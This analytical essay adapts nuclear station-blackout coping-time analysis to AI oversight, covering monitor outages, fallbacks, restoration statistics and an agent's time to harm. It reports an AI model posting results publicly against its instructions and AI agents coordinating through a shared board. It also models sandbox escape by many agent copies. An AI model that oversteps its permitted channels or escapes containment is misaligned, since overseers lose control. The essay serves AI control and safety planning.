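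Plants did less well on the reliability targets. Of 44 operating plants that had committed to 0.975, only eight achieved it when the NRC counted the time that generators were out of service for maintenance while the reactor was running, compared with about 36 without that time. The usual reliability calculation left it out, even though a generator under maintenance can't supply power in a blackout. The 1988 guide had assumed that generators would be out of service for testing and maintenance only about 0.7% of the time.

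The consequences could be serious, because some owners had used the higher target to justify a shorter duration. The worst-case plant has two generators, needs only one, and is the most exposed to grid and weather problems. According to the NRC, a fall in generator reliability from 0.975 to 0.95 at such a plant would add about 1.4 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years if the plant could cope for four hours, but about 0.5 if it could cope for eight. Longer coping times therefore provide some protection against mistakes in the other factors.

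Routine tests could also make generators look more reliable than they were, apparently because they missed some of the faults that mattered in use. Three of 102 operating plants had an average generator reliability below 0.95 in runs that resembled a real emergency, in which a generator has to start and then carry its load. But when the NRC looked more closely at two of the three, it found a reliability of 0.99 or higher in their ordinary records of the last 100 tests and demands.

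Some alternate power sources depended on the supplies they were supposed to replace. In 1998 a tornado cut off one plant's outside power for 28 hours and left one of its emergency generators technically inoperable. The plant also had a blackout generator, but its supporting equipment drew power from a part of the plant that would have lost power in a real blackout. The NRC concluded that if the emergency generators had also failed, the blackout generator might have been unavailable and core damage would have been likely. At another plant, the circuit breakers for the alternate source couldn't connect it to a dead circuit, as they would have to in a blackout. The owner blamed testing that wasn't thorough enough.

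Equipment added because of the rule probably prevented a blackout at Turkey Point in Florida when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992. Before the rule, the plant's two reactors shared two safety-grade diesel generators, and the owner then added two more. During the hurricane, water damaged the switchgear connecting five lower-grade generators, making all five unavailable. About three and a half days into the emergency, one of the original safety-grade generators stopped and took two and a half hours to restart. Without the two new generators, the other original one would have had to carry 19% more than its rated load. The NRC thought it would most likely have failed, leaving the plant with no AC power until the stopped one restarted.

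Hurricane Andrew also showed how a flood could disable several backups at once. The blackout durations plant owners had chosen were short compared with the outages a storm could cause. The NRC found that outside power could take up to four and a half days to return after a hurricane, 28 hours after a tornado, and about eight hours after ice or salt had built up on equipment. At exposed plants, safety depended partly on shutting down at least two hours before a hurricane arrived and on having an alternate power source.

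A duration could also go out of date. In a later notice, also called *Station Blackout* (2012), the NRC acknowledged that the rule did not require a plant's owner to revise the duration once it had been approved. Yet recovery from grid-related power losses was taking longer, though such losses had become much rarer. The median recovery time was 36 minutes in records from 1968 to 1985 and 140 minutes in records from 1980 to 1996.

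### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Honshu, Japan. At the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for refuelling and maintenance. The whole site lost outside power, and emergency diesel generators started at all six units as intended.

About 40 minutes later the first large tsunami wave reached the site, and more followed. The tsunami, which the NRC put at more than 14 metres high, knocked out all AC power at Units 1 to 5. Units 1 and 2 also lost direct-current power, the kind batteries supply, early in the accident, and the remaining units lost theirs later. One air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived.

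The operators tried to keep the fuel cool with what they had left. According to the NRC's *Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013), they lost the ability to cool Unit 1 after several hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 70 hours. The fuel in each unit was damaged soon afterwards.

The American rule didn't apply to the Fukushima plant in Japan, but the accident involved conditions that the American method had deliberately left out. When the NRC developed its rule, it let owners ignore fires, floods and earthquakes when choosing a duration, because it judged that these were unlikely to cause a loss of outside power and that existing requirements protected plants from them well enough. The rule also assumed that only one reactor on a site would lose all its AC power, leaving staff and equipment at the others free to help, but five reactors at Fukushima lost it together.

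The simple formula f × q × P(R > D) treats the loss of outside power, the failure of the emergency generators and the time to restoration as independent, which is a tolerable approximation in most storms. But at Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power and caused a tsunami that flooded the generators. The earthquake and tsunami also wrecked roads, power lines and industry across the region, which delayed repairs. Years of generator tests would not have revealed this risk, because they don't measure whether a generator works under water.

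A longer required duration would not have been enough by itself. Units 2 and 3 kept cooling for much longer than 16 hours, the longest duration in the American table, but still lost it before help could save them. At Unit 1, the flood destroyed much of the equipment that was supposed to provide the coping time. The batteries alone would not have been enough to estimate the coping time either. Units 1 and 2 both lost direct-current power early, but Unit 1 lost cooling within hours while Unit 2 kept it for almost three days.

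### The replies to Fukushima

In July 2011, an NRC task force proposed a minimum coping time of 8 hours for a loss of all AC power. Beyond that, owners would need equipment, procedures and training to keep the fuel cool for 72 hours, and arrangements for outside help to reach the site within that time even if the roads were badly damaged. The task force also wanted the coping equipment to be five to six metres above the plant's design flood level or inside watertight enclosures.

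The NRC never added the 8-hour minimum to the blackout rule. In July 2026, 10 CFR 50.63 still referred to a "specified duration" based on the same four factors. Instead, the NRC added a second set of requirements, beginning with an order to plant owners in March 2012. The order divides the response into three phases. First, the plant relies on installed equipment. Staff then bring in portable equipment, such as pumps and generators, from elsewhere on the site. Finally, supplies and equipment arrive from outside to keep the plant safe for as long as necessary.

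Under this order, the NRC told owners to assume that AC power would not be restored. They also had to plan for every reactor on the site at once and for the loss of normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away the plant's heat. The first duration now has to cover the time until staff can connect the portable equipment, instead of the time until the grid returns. Staff can measure how long the connection takes by practising, but nobody can predict when the grid will return after a disaster.

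In 2019 the NRC turned these requirements into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which covers beyond-design-basis events, meaning events more severe than those the plant's designers had to allow for. According to the notice that announced it, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the rule made the earlier orders generally applicable. Owners must have strategies that work across the whole site and can continue indefinitely with outside help.

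The final rule was weaker than the staff's draft. The commissioners approved it three to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. They had removed requirements to address newly reassessed hazards and to hold drills or exercises, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, though the supporting guidance still covers drills.

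The rule also requires owners to give the portable equipment reasonable protection, but only against natural events no more severe than those the plant was originally designed to withstand. A flood high enough to overwhelm the permanent equipment might reach the portable equipment too. That risk depends largely on where the owner stores the portable equipment and how accurately the designers estimated the worst flood.

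Some newer reactors can go longer without AC power and operators. Westinghouse's AP1000, the design of Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, uses gravity, natural circulation and evaporation to remove heat. It is designed to cool itself for 72 hours without AC power or operators, which gives staff three days to organise outside help before someone has to replenish the water. The task force's 72 hours depended on people bringing equipment into use during an emergency, whereas a passive design does most of that work with built-in features.

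The regulations may change again. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, which would concentrate safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". That could spare owners a lot of work on far-fetched accidents, but it would also make the assessments depend more on the regulator's judgement of which accidents are far-fetched. In 1988 the regulator excluded floods as a cause of blackouts.

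### The four factors for an AI system

All four factors have counterparts in AI. A developer can count its fallbacks, test how often each one works, and log how often it loses oversight and for how long. American experience suggests counting a fallback as failed whenever it is off for maintenance, and testing it with the normal systems switched off.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but a coding agent that has fully stopped may be able to stay that way indefinitely. The model guarding a hospital network is more like a reactor, because the threat continues after the model stops. Its position is worse in one respect, since attackers may step up their efforts once they notice the model is down, while decay heat declines along a curve that engineers can calculate in advance.

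| Nuclear plant | AI system |
|---|---|
| Redundancy of on-site emergency power | The number of separate fallbacks, such as a second monitor, an automatic halt or an on-call engineer, compared with the number needed |
| Reliability of that power | The share of recent drills and real demands in which each fallback worked, counting time out of service as failure |
| Frequency of losing outside power | How often the normal monitors, staff, network or power supply are lost |
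| Probable time to restore outside power | The time until oversight is working again and staff have reviewed what the system did in the gap |
| **Main difference:** decay heat continues after shutdown | A halted model produces no decay heat, but a service that depends on it may still need control |

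## Calculating a duration from outage and restoration records

A developer can combine the four nuclear factors in one short calculation once it has set a limit on how often a loss may outlast the system's ability to cope. The hardest part is estimating restoration times, because the result depends on rare, very long outages, and most records contain few of them.

### The formula

Suppose a company loses its normal monitoring λ times a year (λ is the Greek letter lambda), and its fallback has a probability of failure on demand, p, which is the chance that it doesn't work when called on. The company then has λ × p uncovered losses a year, meaning losses in which neither the monitor nor the fallback works. If R is again the restoration time, the yearly frequency of uncovered losses that outlast a given time T is

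F = λ × p × P(R > T).

This is the nuclear blackout formula with λ and p in place of f and q. To get a duration from it, the company decides on the largest F it will tolerate and rearranges:

P(R > T) ≤ F ÷ (λ × p).

The required duration, D, is the shortest T that meets this condition. The right-hand side is the ε in the earlier condition P(R ≤ D) ≥ 1 − ε, so a company can't choose ε sensibly until it knows how often uncovered losses happen.

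The tolerable F depends on how bad the outcome would be. In *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants*, the 1988 technical study behind the American blackout rule, Baranowsky concluded that all plants could keep core melts caused by blackouts to around one in 100,000 reactor-years or fewer. To do so, a plant would have to withstand a blackout for two to four hours, perhaps eight, and have generators that worked at least 95% of the time and rarely failed together. AI developers have no agreed target, and a developer that sets a limit for each system also has to account for the total across systems. If 100 separately monitored systems each have an F of 0.001 a year, the company should expect one such loss every ten years.

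Like the nuclear version, the formula leaves out shared causes. It also assumes that R ends when either the normal arrangement or the fallback comes back. At a nuclear plant, the outside supply usually comes back first. Baranowsky gives a median of 0.6 hours to restore it, against 8 hours to repair a diesel generator.

A very good fallback can reduce the required coping time to zero. If monitoring fails twice a year and the fallback fails once in 2,000 attempts, then λ × p is 0.001, which is acceptable to a company that tolerates an F of 0.001. A reviewer should distrust a coping time of zero because it depends entirely on a fallback failure rate that few developers could demonstrate.

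### One median, three durations

An invented company loses monitoring twice a year, and its fallback fails once in 20 attempts. It has 0.1 uncovered losses a year, or one every ten years. The company will tolerate one uncovered loss longer than the required duration, T, every thousand years, so the chance that a given uncovered loss outlasts T must be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1%. Half of the repairs in its records take less than an hour, but T could be less than seven hours or almost three days, depending on how long the other half take.

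| Distribution of restoration times (median 1 hour) | Average | Chance of outlasting 8 hours | Chance of outlasting 24 hours | T for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.4 hours | 0.4% | About 1 in 17 million | 6.6 hours |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1.2 | 2.1 hours | 4% | 0.4% | 16 hours |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1.8 | 5.1 hours | 12% | 4% | 66 hours |

In an exponential distribution, the chance that a repair finishes in the next hour is the same however long it has already taken. With a median of one hour, half the outages end in the first hour, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. After 6.6 hours only 1% are left. For a median m, the formula is

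T = m × log₂(λp ÷ F).

This might suit a fault that staff always fix the same way, such as a crashed program that somebody has to find and restart.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the restoration times follow the familiar bell curve. The log standard deviation, σ, describes how widely the times spread as ratios. When σ is 1.2, about two-thirds of repairs take between 18 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. When it is 1.8, the same share take between 10 minutes and 6 hours. The formula becomes

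T = m × e^(zσ),

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the tolerated share in the upper tail, about 2.33 for 1%. Because σ is in the exponent, a moderate increase in the spread multiplies the duration. Going from 1.2 to 1.8 makes T four times as long without moving the median by a minute.

Repair times tend to be lognormal when several factors multiply their length. A fault may take three times as long to fix if it happens at night, nine times as long if it is also one nobody has seen before, and longer still if the spare part is in another city. Under this distribution, a long outage is also evidence that something unusual is wrong. If the monitor has already been down for eight hours, the exponential assumption gives an even chance that it will be back within one more hour, while the lognormal assumption with σ at 1.8 gives an even chance that it will stay down for at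 least eight more.

The shape of the distribution also affects how much a better fallback shortens the required duration. If the company halves p to one failure in 40, it can let 2% of uncovered losses outlast T. The required duration then drops from 6.6 to 5.6 hours on the exponential assumption, and from 66 to 40 hours with σ at 1.8.

The sample claim for a coding agent, described earlier, allowed the company to miss its four-hour deadline for restoration and review in five losses out of 1,000. Under the exponential assumption, the company could meet that target with a median of 31 minutes. The median would have to be 11 minutes with σ at 1.2, and just over two minutes with σ at 1.8. A company with outages that variable would do better to work on the long ones than to speed up a typical repair.

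### What nuclear plants recorded

American analysts have been fitting curves of this kind to losses of outside power for about 40 years. Baranowsky classified 64 losses from 1968 to 1985 by cause. Faults at the plant accounted for 46, at a rate of 0.087 a year, with a median restoration time of 0.3 hours. There were 12 grid failures, at 0.018 a year, with a median of 0.6 hours. Severe weather caused only six losses, at 0.009 a year, but half of those lasted more than 4.5 hours. The curve Baranowsky fitted to these six put the median at 3.5 hours, which shows how imprecise a curve fitted to so few events can be.

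Across all causes, the median outage lasted 0.6 hours, and plants had power back within three hours in 90% of cases. An exponential distribution with the same median would have 90% of outages end within two hours. A lognormal distribution that matches both of Baranowsky's figures has a σ of about 1.3 and has 99% of outages end within around 11 hours, compared with four hours for the exponential.

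*Recovery of Power Probabilities for Dresden IPE*, by Buell, applies Baranowsky's curves to the Dresden plant in Illinois, and the results show the heavy tail more clearly. Baranowsky had estimated how often outside power would be lost for longer than various durations at five groups of sites. Buell divided each of those frequencies by the total frequency of losses, which gives P(R > T) directly. In Dresden's group, which had the fewest long outages, the chance that power is still off is 6.2% after two hours, 3.0% after four, 1.4% after eight and 0.6% after 16. Each doubling of the time roughly halves the chance. On an exponential curve, each doubling would square the chance, so 6.2% at two hours would become about one in 70,000 at eight, about a thousandth of Buell's figure.

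At the worst group of sites, which face severe storms and have no special protection against them, 13% of losses last more than eight hours. To cover 99% of losses, a plant in Dresden's group would need about 12 hours and a plant in the worst group about 24. The 24-hour figure is weaker than it looks because it is extrapolated. Buell took only the values for 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours from Baranowsky and filled in the rest. Beyond 16 hours, he assumed that the chance of a loss lasting longer falls by a fixed proportion every hour, although at Dresden's group of sites it had been falling more slowly than that. Anyone who needs a duration longer than the longest outages on record has to make a similar assumption.

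The NRC commissioned a new analysis after the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off outside power to nine American reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2005, separated faults in the switchyard from other faults at the plant. It found 0.036 losses of outside power per year of reactor operation. Grid failures caused 52% of them, switchyard faults 29%, weather 13% and other plant faults 6%. Losses during operation had become much less frequent since 1968, but they lasted longer on average in 1997–2004 than in 1986–1996.

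The laboratory has updated the figures regularly since then. The latest version, *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024), counts 32 losses in 1,362 years of reactor operation between 2009 and 2023, or 0.023 a year. For restoration times, it uses a longer period, 1997 to 2023, and includes losses at reactors that were shut down.

| Cause | Losses during operation, 2009–2023 | Losses per reactor-year | Median restoration | σ | Longer than 4 hours | Longer than 8 hours | Longer than 24 hours |
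|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 6 | 0.0044 | 1.7 hours | 2.19 | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Switchyard | 9 | 0.0066 | 1.4 hours | 1.69 | 27% | 15% | 4.6% |
| Grid | 7 | 0.0051 | 1.4 hours | 1.36 | 22% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Weather | 10 | 0.0073 | 6.2 hours | 1.99 | 59% | 45% | 25% |

As in the invented example, the medians for switchyard and grid losses are close, about two minutes apart, but a switchyard loss is more than twice as likely to last over a day. On Johnson and Ma's fitted curves, a duration of about 34 hours would cover 99% of grid losses, but it would take about 71 hours to cover the same share of switchyard losses.

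When losses have several causes, the yearly frequency of losses that outlast T, before allowing for the fallback, is the sum over causes of λ × P(R > T). For eight hours, the values in the table add up to about 0.0059 a year. At a plant where both emergency generators fail in one loss out of 400, the frequency of blackouts longer than eight hours would be 0.0059 ÷ 400, or about one in 68,000 years. Weather accounts for 31% of the losses during operation but about two-thirds of those that last more than a day. If the plant reduced only the number of quick switchyard faults, the required duration would stay nearly the same.

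Analysts can estimate p from other records that the laboratory keeps. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) evaluated the unreliability of emergency power at 93 reactors from 1998 to 2024. An AI developer would need both kinds of record, one for losses and repairs and another for its fallbacks.

### Long outages on the public grid

Outages elsewhere in the power network are also very uneven. American electricity customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, according to T&D World's *U.S. Power Outages Nearly Double in 2024, Driven by Major Weather Events* (2025). Major weather events accounted for about 80% of that time, and Hurricane Helene cut off about 5.9 million customers. A data centre that had estimated its outages from a year without hurricanes would have greatly underestimated how long it might be without power.

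The 11 hours are a yearly total per customer, which could come from one long outage or many short ones, so nobody can calculate T from them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *EAGLE-I Power Outage Data 2024* is more useful because it records the number of customers without power in each county every 15 minutes, using utilities' public outage maps. An analyst can use it to trace how quickly a county recovered after a storm, but not how long any particular customer was without power.

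A site may recover much faster or slower than its surroundings. Baranowsky notes that in the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, one nuclear plant in New England had power again within about half an hour, while the whole grid took 24 hours or more. Grid operators usually reconnect power stations first because they need them to supply everyone else. A data centre consumes power, so its owner shouldn't assume the same priority.

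### Estimating from few events

Nuclear analysts have decades of records from about a hundred reactors and still find it hard to estimate how likely very long outages are. A single AI developer would probably find it harder, because it may have records of only a dozen outages from the past two years.

A frequency estimated from only a few losses is uncertain. Suppose the invented company bases its figure of two losses a year on four losses in two years. A true frequency of 4.6 a year would produce four or fewer losses in two years about one time in 20, so 4.6 is the upper 95% confidence bound. Setting λ to 4.6 raises the required duration from 6.6 hours to about 8 on the exponential assumption, and from 66 hours to about 112 with σ at 1.8.

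A record with no losses doesn't justify a frequency of zero. If a company has gone one year without losing its monitor, the upper 95% bound is three losses a year. Johnson and Ma faced this problem because their data contained no grid failures in 121 reactor-years of shutdown. They used a standard statistical rule, the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event to the count. That gives 0.5 ÷ 121, or about one loss in 240 reactor-years of shutdown, with an upper limit of about one in 63.

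The spread of restoration times is even harder to estimate. The standard error of σ is roughly σ ÷ √(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of outages. With 20 outages and an estimate of 1.8, the standard error is 0.29. Lowering or raising σ by that amount changes the invented company's required duration from 66 hours to 33 or 130. The company also cannot rely on its worst recorded outage, because a record of 20 outages has an 82% chance of containing none of the longest 1%. It would need about 300 outages, or 150 years of records at two losses a year, to be 95% sure of including even one.

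An outage that hasn't ended when the analyst collects the data causes a different error. In an invented record, nine outages lasted 15 hours in total and a tenth has been going on for 45. Leaving out the unfinished outage gives an average of 1.7 hours. Counting it as finished at 45 hours gives an average of six, which is still too low because the outage will last longer. The usual remedy is to treat it as lasting at least 45 hours. Assuming durations are exponentially distributed, the estimate is then the total time, 60 hours, divided by the nine finished outages, or 6.7 hours. This error affects short records most, because the longest outages are the most likely to be unfinished when the record ends.

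Analysts can lengthen a record by going further back, but old data may describe a system that no longer exists. Restoration times in Johnson and Ma's data rose between 1997 and 2023 at a rate that would double them about every ten years. The rise was clear for all losses combined and for losses during shutdown, but not for losses during operation. Including earlier years would therefore have made restoration look too quick. Data from 2009 onwards would have been more current, but they didn't fit a lognormal curve, so Johnson and Ma started from 1997.

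That choice is open to criticism because a poor fit might mean that recent outages no longer follow a lognormal curve. It also greatly raised the average duration of losses caused by the plant itself. The laboratory's 2018 update, which used data going back to 1988, gave an average of 4.5 hours. The new average is 18.6 hours, based on 16 events. The median rose much less, from 0.9 to 1.7 hours, because a few very long outages can greatly raise the average but barely affect the median.

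The other way to get more data is to pool records from different sites. Baranowsky found that a large share of the grid failures came from one utility's system, so the national average was misleading for nearly everybody. Johnson and Ma tested for such differences before pooling. They found no clear variation between plants in switchyard or grid losses during operation, so they used a single industry-wide rate for each. Weather losses did vary, with estimated rates ranging from about one loss in 12,000 years at the best-placed plants to one in 38 years at the worst.

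For weather, they used empirical Bayes, which estimates how the true rate varies from plant to plant and then adjusts each plant's own rate towards the average. In their fitted model, a plant's rate is (0.62 + n) ÷ (83.5 + t), where n is the number of weather losses the plant has had in t further years of operation. After ten years without a loss, the estimated rate is one loss in 151 years, compared with zero from the plant's own record. After two losses in ten years, it is one in 36 years, compared with one in five from the plant's own record. A young AI company could use the same method on shared industry records if other companies published them.

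Analysts can group the same power losses by plant, region, grid or year and find differences in more than one of these groupings. *Loss of Offsite Power 2007 Update* (2010) reports that when this happened, the laboratory's analysts used their judgement to choose which result to use.

Li (2014), in *Loss of Offsite Power Frequency Calculation II*, shows how much such judgements can change the estimate. Li estimated how often Callaway, an inland plant in Missouri, would lose offsite power by taking the losses at American reactors from 2003 to 2012 and excluding those that couldn't happen there, including losses caused by hurricanes and by faults that Callaway's switchyard design would have prevented. That left 17 losses in 1,036 reactor-years, or 0.016 a year, roughly half the industry average of about 0.03. Each exclusion may be correct, but the procedure can only lower the estimate, because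 it removes faults that Callaway's design prevents and the analyst has no list of faults that only that design could cause.

Li's 17 losses also came from only ten occurrences, several of which hit two or three reactors at once. Treating the losses as independent makes the record look larger than it is. *Loss of Offsite Power 2008 Update* (2010) warns that its confidence interval for grid losses in 2003 is too narrow for this reason. When Johnson and Ma analyse restoration times, they count a loss that affects several reactors at one site as a single event and use the longest time. If one cloud failure disables the monitors of 20 products, an AI developer should likewise count one event and use the longest restoration time, because it has observed only one repair.

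A third option is to count near misses. After the 2003 blackout, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, had too few grid failures to analyse, so it added events it suspected were precursors. A developer could likewise add occasions when its monitor slowed down or dropped part of its work. That would help only if near misses take about as long to recover from as full failures, and a slow monitor may recover much faster than one that has failed completely.

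### What records an AI developer could use

The status pages of cloud companies and model providers are the public records closest to what a developer needs. They list when each incident began and when the company considered it resolved. After a large failure, some companies also publish an account of the cause and the repair. Surveys of data-centre operators cover power, cooling and network failures across many sites. Inside a company, the software that alerts engineers logs when it sent each alert and when somebody acknowledged it.

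A status page mostly covers interruptions that customers notice. When a model stops answering, customers complain within minutes, but the agents running on it have also stopped. A monitor can crash while the model keeps working, and because customers notice nothing, the failure may never appear on the page. The public record is therefore most complete for the less dangerous kind of loss. Developers seldom publish how long their monitoring has been down. Nuclear plant owners, by contrast, file reports on individual losses of outside power, and Johnson and Ma built their list of events from those reports.

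The times on a status page may also be the wrong ones to use. The listed start is often when staff confirmed the incident, which can be well after the fault. The listed end is when service returned, which leaves out the review of what the agents did during the outage. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem. Baranowsky describes an owner who reported that outside power took six hours to return. One supply had returned after eight minutes, which was enough to end the loss, and six hours was the time until all of them were back. At other plants, operators reconnected outside power long after it became available, because the emergency generators were running well and reconnecting was not urgent.

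Johnson and Ma's database has three times for each power loss: when power returned or could have returned to the switchyard, when operators could have reconnected the safety equipment, and when they actually did. Johnson and Ma use the second, which requires an engineer to judge when reconnection was possible. An AI developer could record when the monitor was ready to restart, when it did restart, and when the review was finished. Only the last is safe to use as R for a claim that includes the review.

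A developer that takes λ and the restoration times from different sources can misestimate F by a large factor. Suppose a company's safety team counts two serious monitoring failures a year, while its automatic log records those two plus 18 interruptions of a few seconds. The company will get the correct F from either list if it uses that list for both inputs. With the longer list, λ is ten times as high and the share of losses that outlast T is a tenth as large, so the changes cancel out. If the company takes λ from the safety team's count and the restoration times from the automatic log, it will underestimate F by a factor of ten.

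Response times for on-call engineers are easier to collect, but they leave out the time spent on detection, repair and review. They can also have a long tail. Suppose that engineers acknowledge 98% of alerts within five minutes but take seven hours to acknowledge the other 2% because they are asleep. The median is at most five minutes, but a company that can let only 1% of uncovered losses outlast T needs a T of more than seven hours, because the repair still has to follow. Automatic calls to a second and third engineer would shorten the required duration far more than training the first one to respond in two minutes instead of five.

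Surveys of data-centre operators cover many sites, but a survey that sorts outages into broad bands, such as "more than 24 hours", can't show whether the longest lasted two days or two weeks. The companies that answer may also differ from those that don't. And a survey of whole facilities won't show how often one customer's monitoring program went down while the data centre stayed up.

A developer that wants to use the formula will mostly have to keep its own log. For each loss of monitoring, the log should record the cause, the last action the monitor checked, whether each fallback worked, and when the review finished, and it should mark unfinished cases. Even a careful log becomes less useful each time the developer replaces its monitor or reorganises its on-call staff. Nuclear analysts can treat 15 years of data as current because reactors change slowly, but an AI developer may rebuild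 its monitoring several times in two years.

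## How long an unsupervised AI system can run before serious harm

A developer with good outage records can estimate how long a loss of oversight may last. To judge whether that is too long, the developer also needs to know the time to harm, which runs from the start of the loss until an unacceptable outcome could occur if nothing intervenes. An agent that keeps working through an outage can be considered safe only for that long. One that halts itself may stay safe for much longer, provided it halts early enough.

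Engineers who design safety systems already work with periods of this kind. They call them process safety time in chemical plants and the fault-tolerant time interval in cars.

### Two measures from engineering

Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains the standard for automatic safety systems in chemical plants and similar industries. Process safety time is the time between a failure in the process, or in its ordinary control system, and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does not act.

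Suppose a reactor vessel runs at 80°C and bursts at 140°C. Its cooling fails and the temperature climbs by 2°C a minute, so the process safety time, from the failure to the burst, is 30 minutes. A safety system trips at 110°C and opens a valve to let in emergency coolant. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time at the trip point, which here gives 15 minutes before the trip and 15 minutes to respond. But if the coolant takes six minutes to stop the rise, the valve has to be open within nine minutes of the trip. A related standard, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, allows for this delay by ending the period when the protective action must be complete, which for this valve is 24 minutes after the cooling fails.

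Process safety time depends only on the process. A stronger vessel would extend the 30 minutes, while a faster valve would only use up less of them. Similarly, a developer can lengthen an agent's time to harm by removing a permission, but not by installing a faster monitor.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). The chipmaker Texas Instruments describes it as similar to process safety time. An engineering blog post, *FTTI* (2024), gives the example of a car that accelerates when the driver hasn't asked it to, where the interval is 500 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres in that time. If a self-test takes up to 200 milliseconds to find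 the fault, the car has 300 milliseconds left to cut the power.

Both measures depend on deciding when the hazardous event begins. Car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but *Process Improvements* reports that they usually rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event starts. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticises ISO 26262 for telling engineers to identify the interval and divide it up with very little guidance on how.

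Primatech distinguishes a hazardous event, which can cause harm, from a harmful event, which has caused it. An AI developer must also decide which of these ends the period. If an agent makes a customer database public at 14:00 and a stranger copies it at 15:30, the developer should end the period at 14:00, because it cannot control when someone copies the data.

### What determines an agent's time to harm

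Speed is the easiest factor to measure. Hugging Face's forensic timeline of the July 2026 attack, as reported in The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026), lists about 17,600 actions in four and a half days without human intervention, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of them failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), so the count overstates how quickly the agents advanced. But an agent that can try again within seconds can make progress even if it fails often. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that people may lose effective control of an AI system simply because it takes in information and acts much faster than they do.

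An agent's permissions determine how many actions it would need to take to cause serious harm. An agent that can only read files has to find some other way to affect the world, while one that can run code or move money may need only a single command. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that take actions directly rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

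Running more copies shortens the time to harm if the agents have to search for something, such as a flaw in a sandbox. If one agent would take M hours on average to find a flaw, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, then n independent copies have a probability ε of finding it within about

T = ε × M ÷ n.

This approximation works when ε is small. Two hundred copies reach any given level of risk 200 times as fast as one. In practice, copies of one model may waste effort by trying the same things, or they may do better than the formula predicts if they can share what they learn. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, describes how OpenAI's agents set up a message board on a shared software service, and discoveries posted there from one task influenced what agents did in others.

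The time to serious harm also depends on whether staff can reverse an action. In its July account of a long-running model, OpenAI says it told the model to post some results only to the company's internal chat. After about an hour, the model had found a way to post them on a public website as well. The company closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. This did little harm because the results concerned a faster way to train a small language model, but a developer could not recall a leaked password or a set of model weights either. If the agent had only overwritten a file, staff could have prevented harm by restoring a backup before it expired or somebody relied on the wrong file.

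Finally, small errors can accumulate without any single action looking dangerous. Suppose 200 sessions each make one code change every ten minutes, all the changes go live without review, and one in 100,000 contains a disastrous mistake. The chance of a disaster reaches 1% after about 1,000 changes, or 50 minutes, even if the agent has no bad intentions. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version in which an agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard people use to judge its later work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch it may have the same bias after some months.

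### The same agent in two settings

A hypothetical coding agent takes one action every 20 seconds. In the first setting, it has write access to production, the live systems that customers use. The quickest way it can cause a serious failure is to take six actions, which last two minutes, followed by a five-minute automatic release. Its time to harm is therefore seven minutes.

In the second setting, the agent works in a sealed test environment with no network connection and no real data, so it can't cause serious harm until it escapes. The shortest possible time to harm is close to zero because the agent might find a flaw with its first command, so the car industry's definition isn't useful here. The company has to choose a tolerable probability of escape instead. If it accepts a 1% chance, and one agent would take 10,000 hours on average to escape, the time to harm is about 100 hours, or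 four days.

| Setting | What has to happen before serious harm | Time to harm, one agent | Time to harm, 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to production | Six actions, then an automatic release | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Sealed test environment | An agent finds a way out (1% chance) | About 4 days | About 30 minutes |

Extra copies make no difference in production, where the agent doesn't need time to work out what to do and has to wait for the release. In the sealed environment, they cut the time from four days to half an hour. A company that tested its sandbox with one agent and then ran 200 would greatly overestimate how much time it had.

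As with the emergency coolant, the deadline for acting comes before the harm, so the company also has less than the full seven minutes. The earlier sample claim for a coding agent allowed five minutes for the agent to halt. In this example the agent has started the release after two minutes, and halting it at minute five doesn't stop the release. The company must either halt the agent within two minutes or make sure that the halt also blocks releases.

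The company needs evidence for the figure of 10,000 hours. If it sets agents to attack the sandbox and none escapes in 30,000 agent-hours, it can be 95% confident that the average time to escape is at least 10,000 agent-hours. Two hundred copies could finish that test in about six days. The calculation assumes that the agents try as hard in the test as they ever would, and that their hourly chance of escaping stays constant. A new model could escape within minutes if it recognises a flaw that its predecessor missed.

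### How far monitoring lags behind

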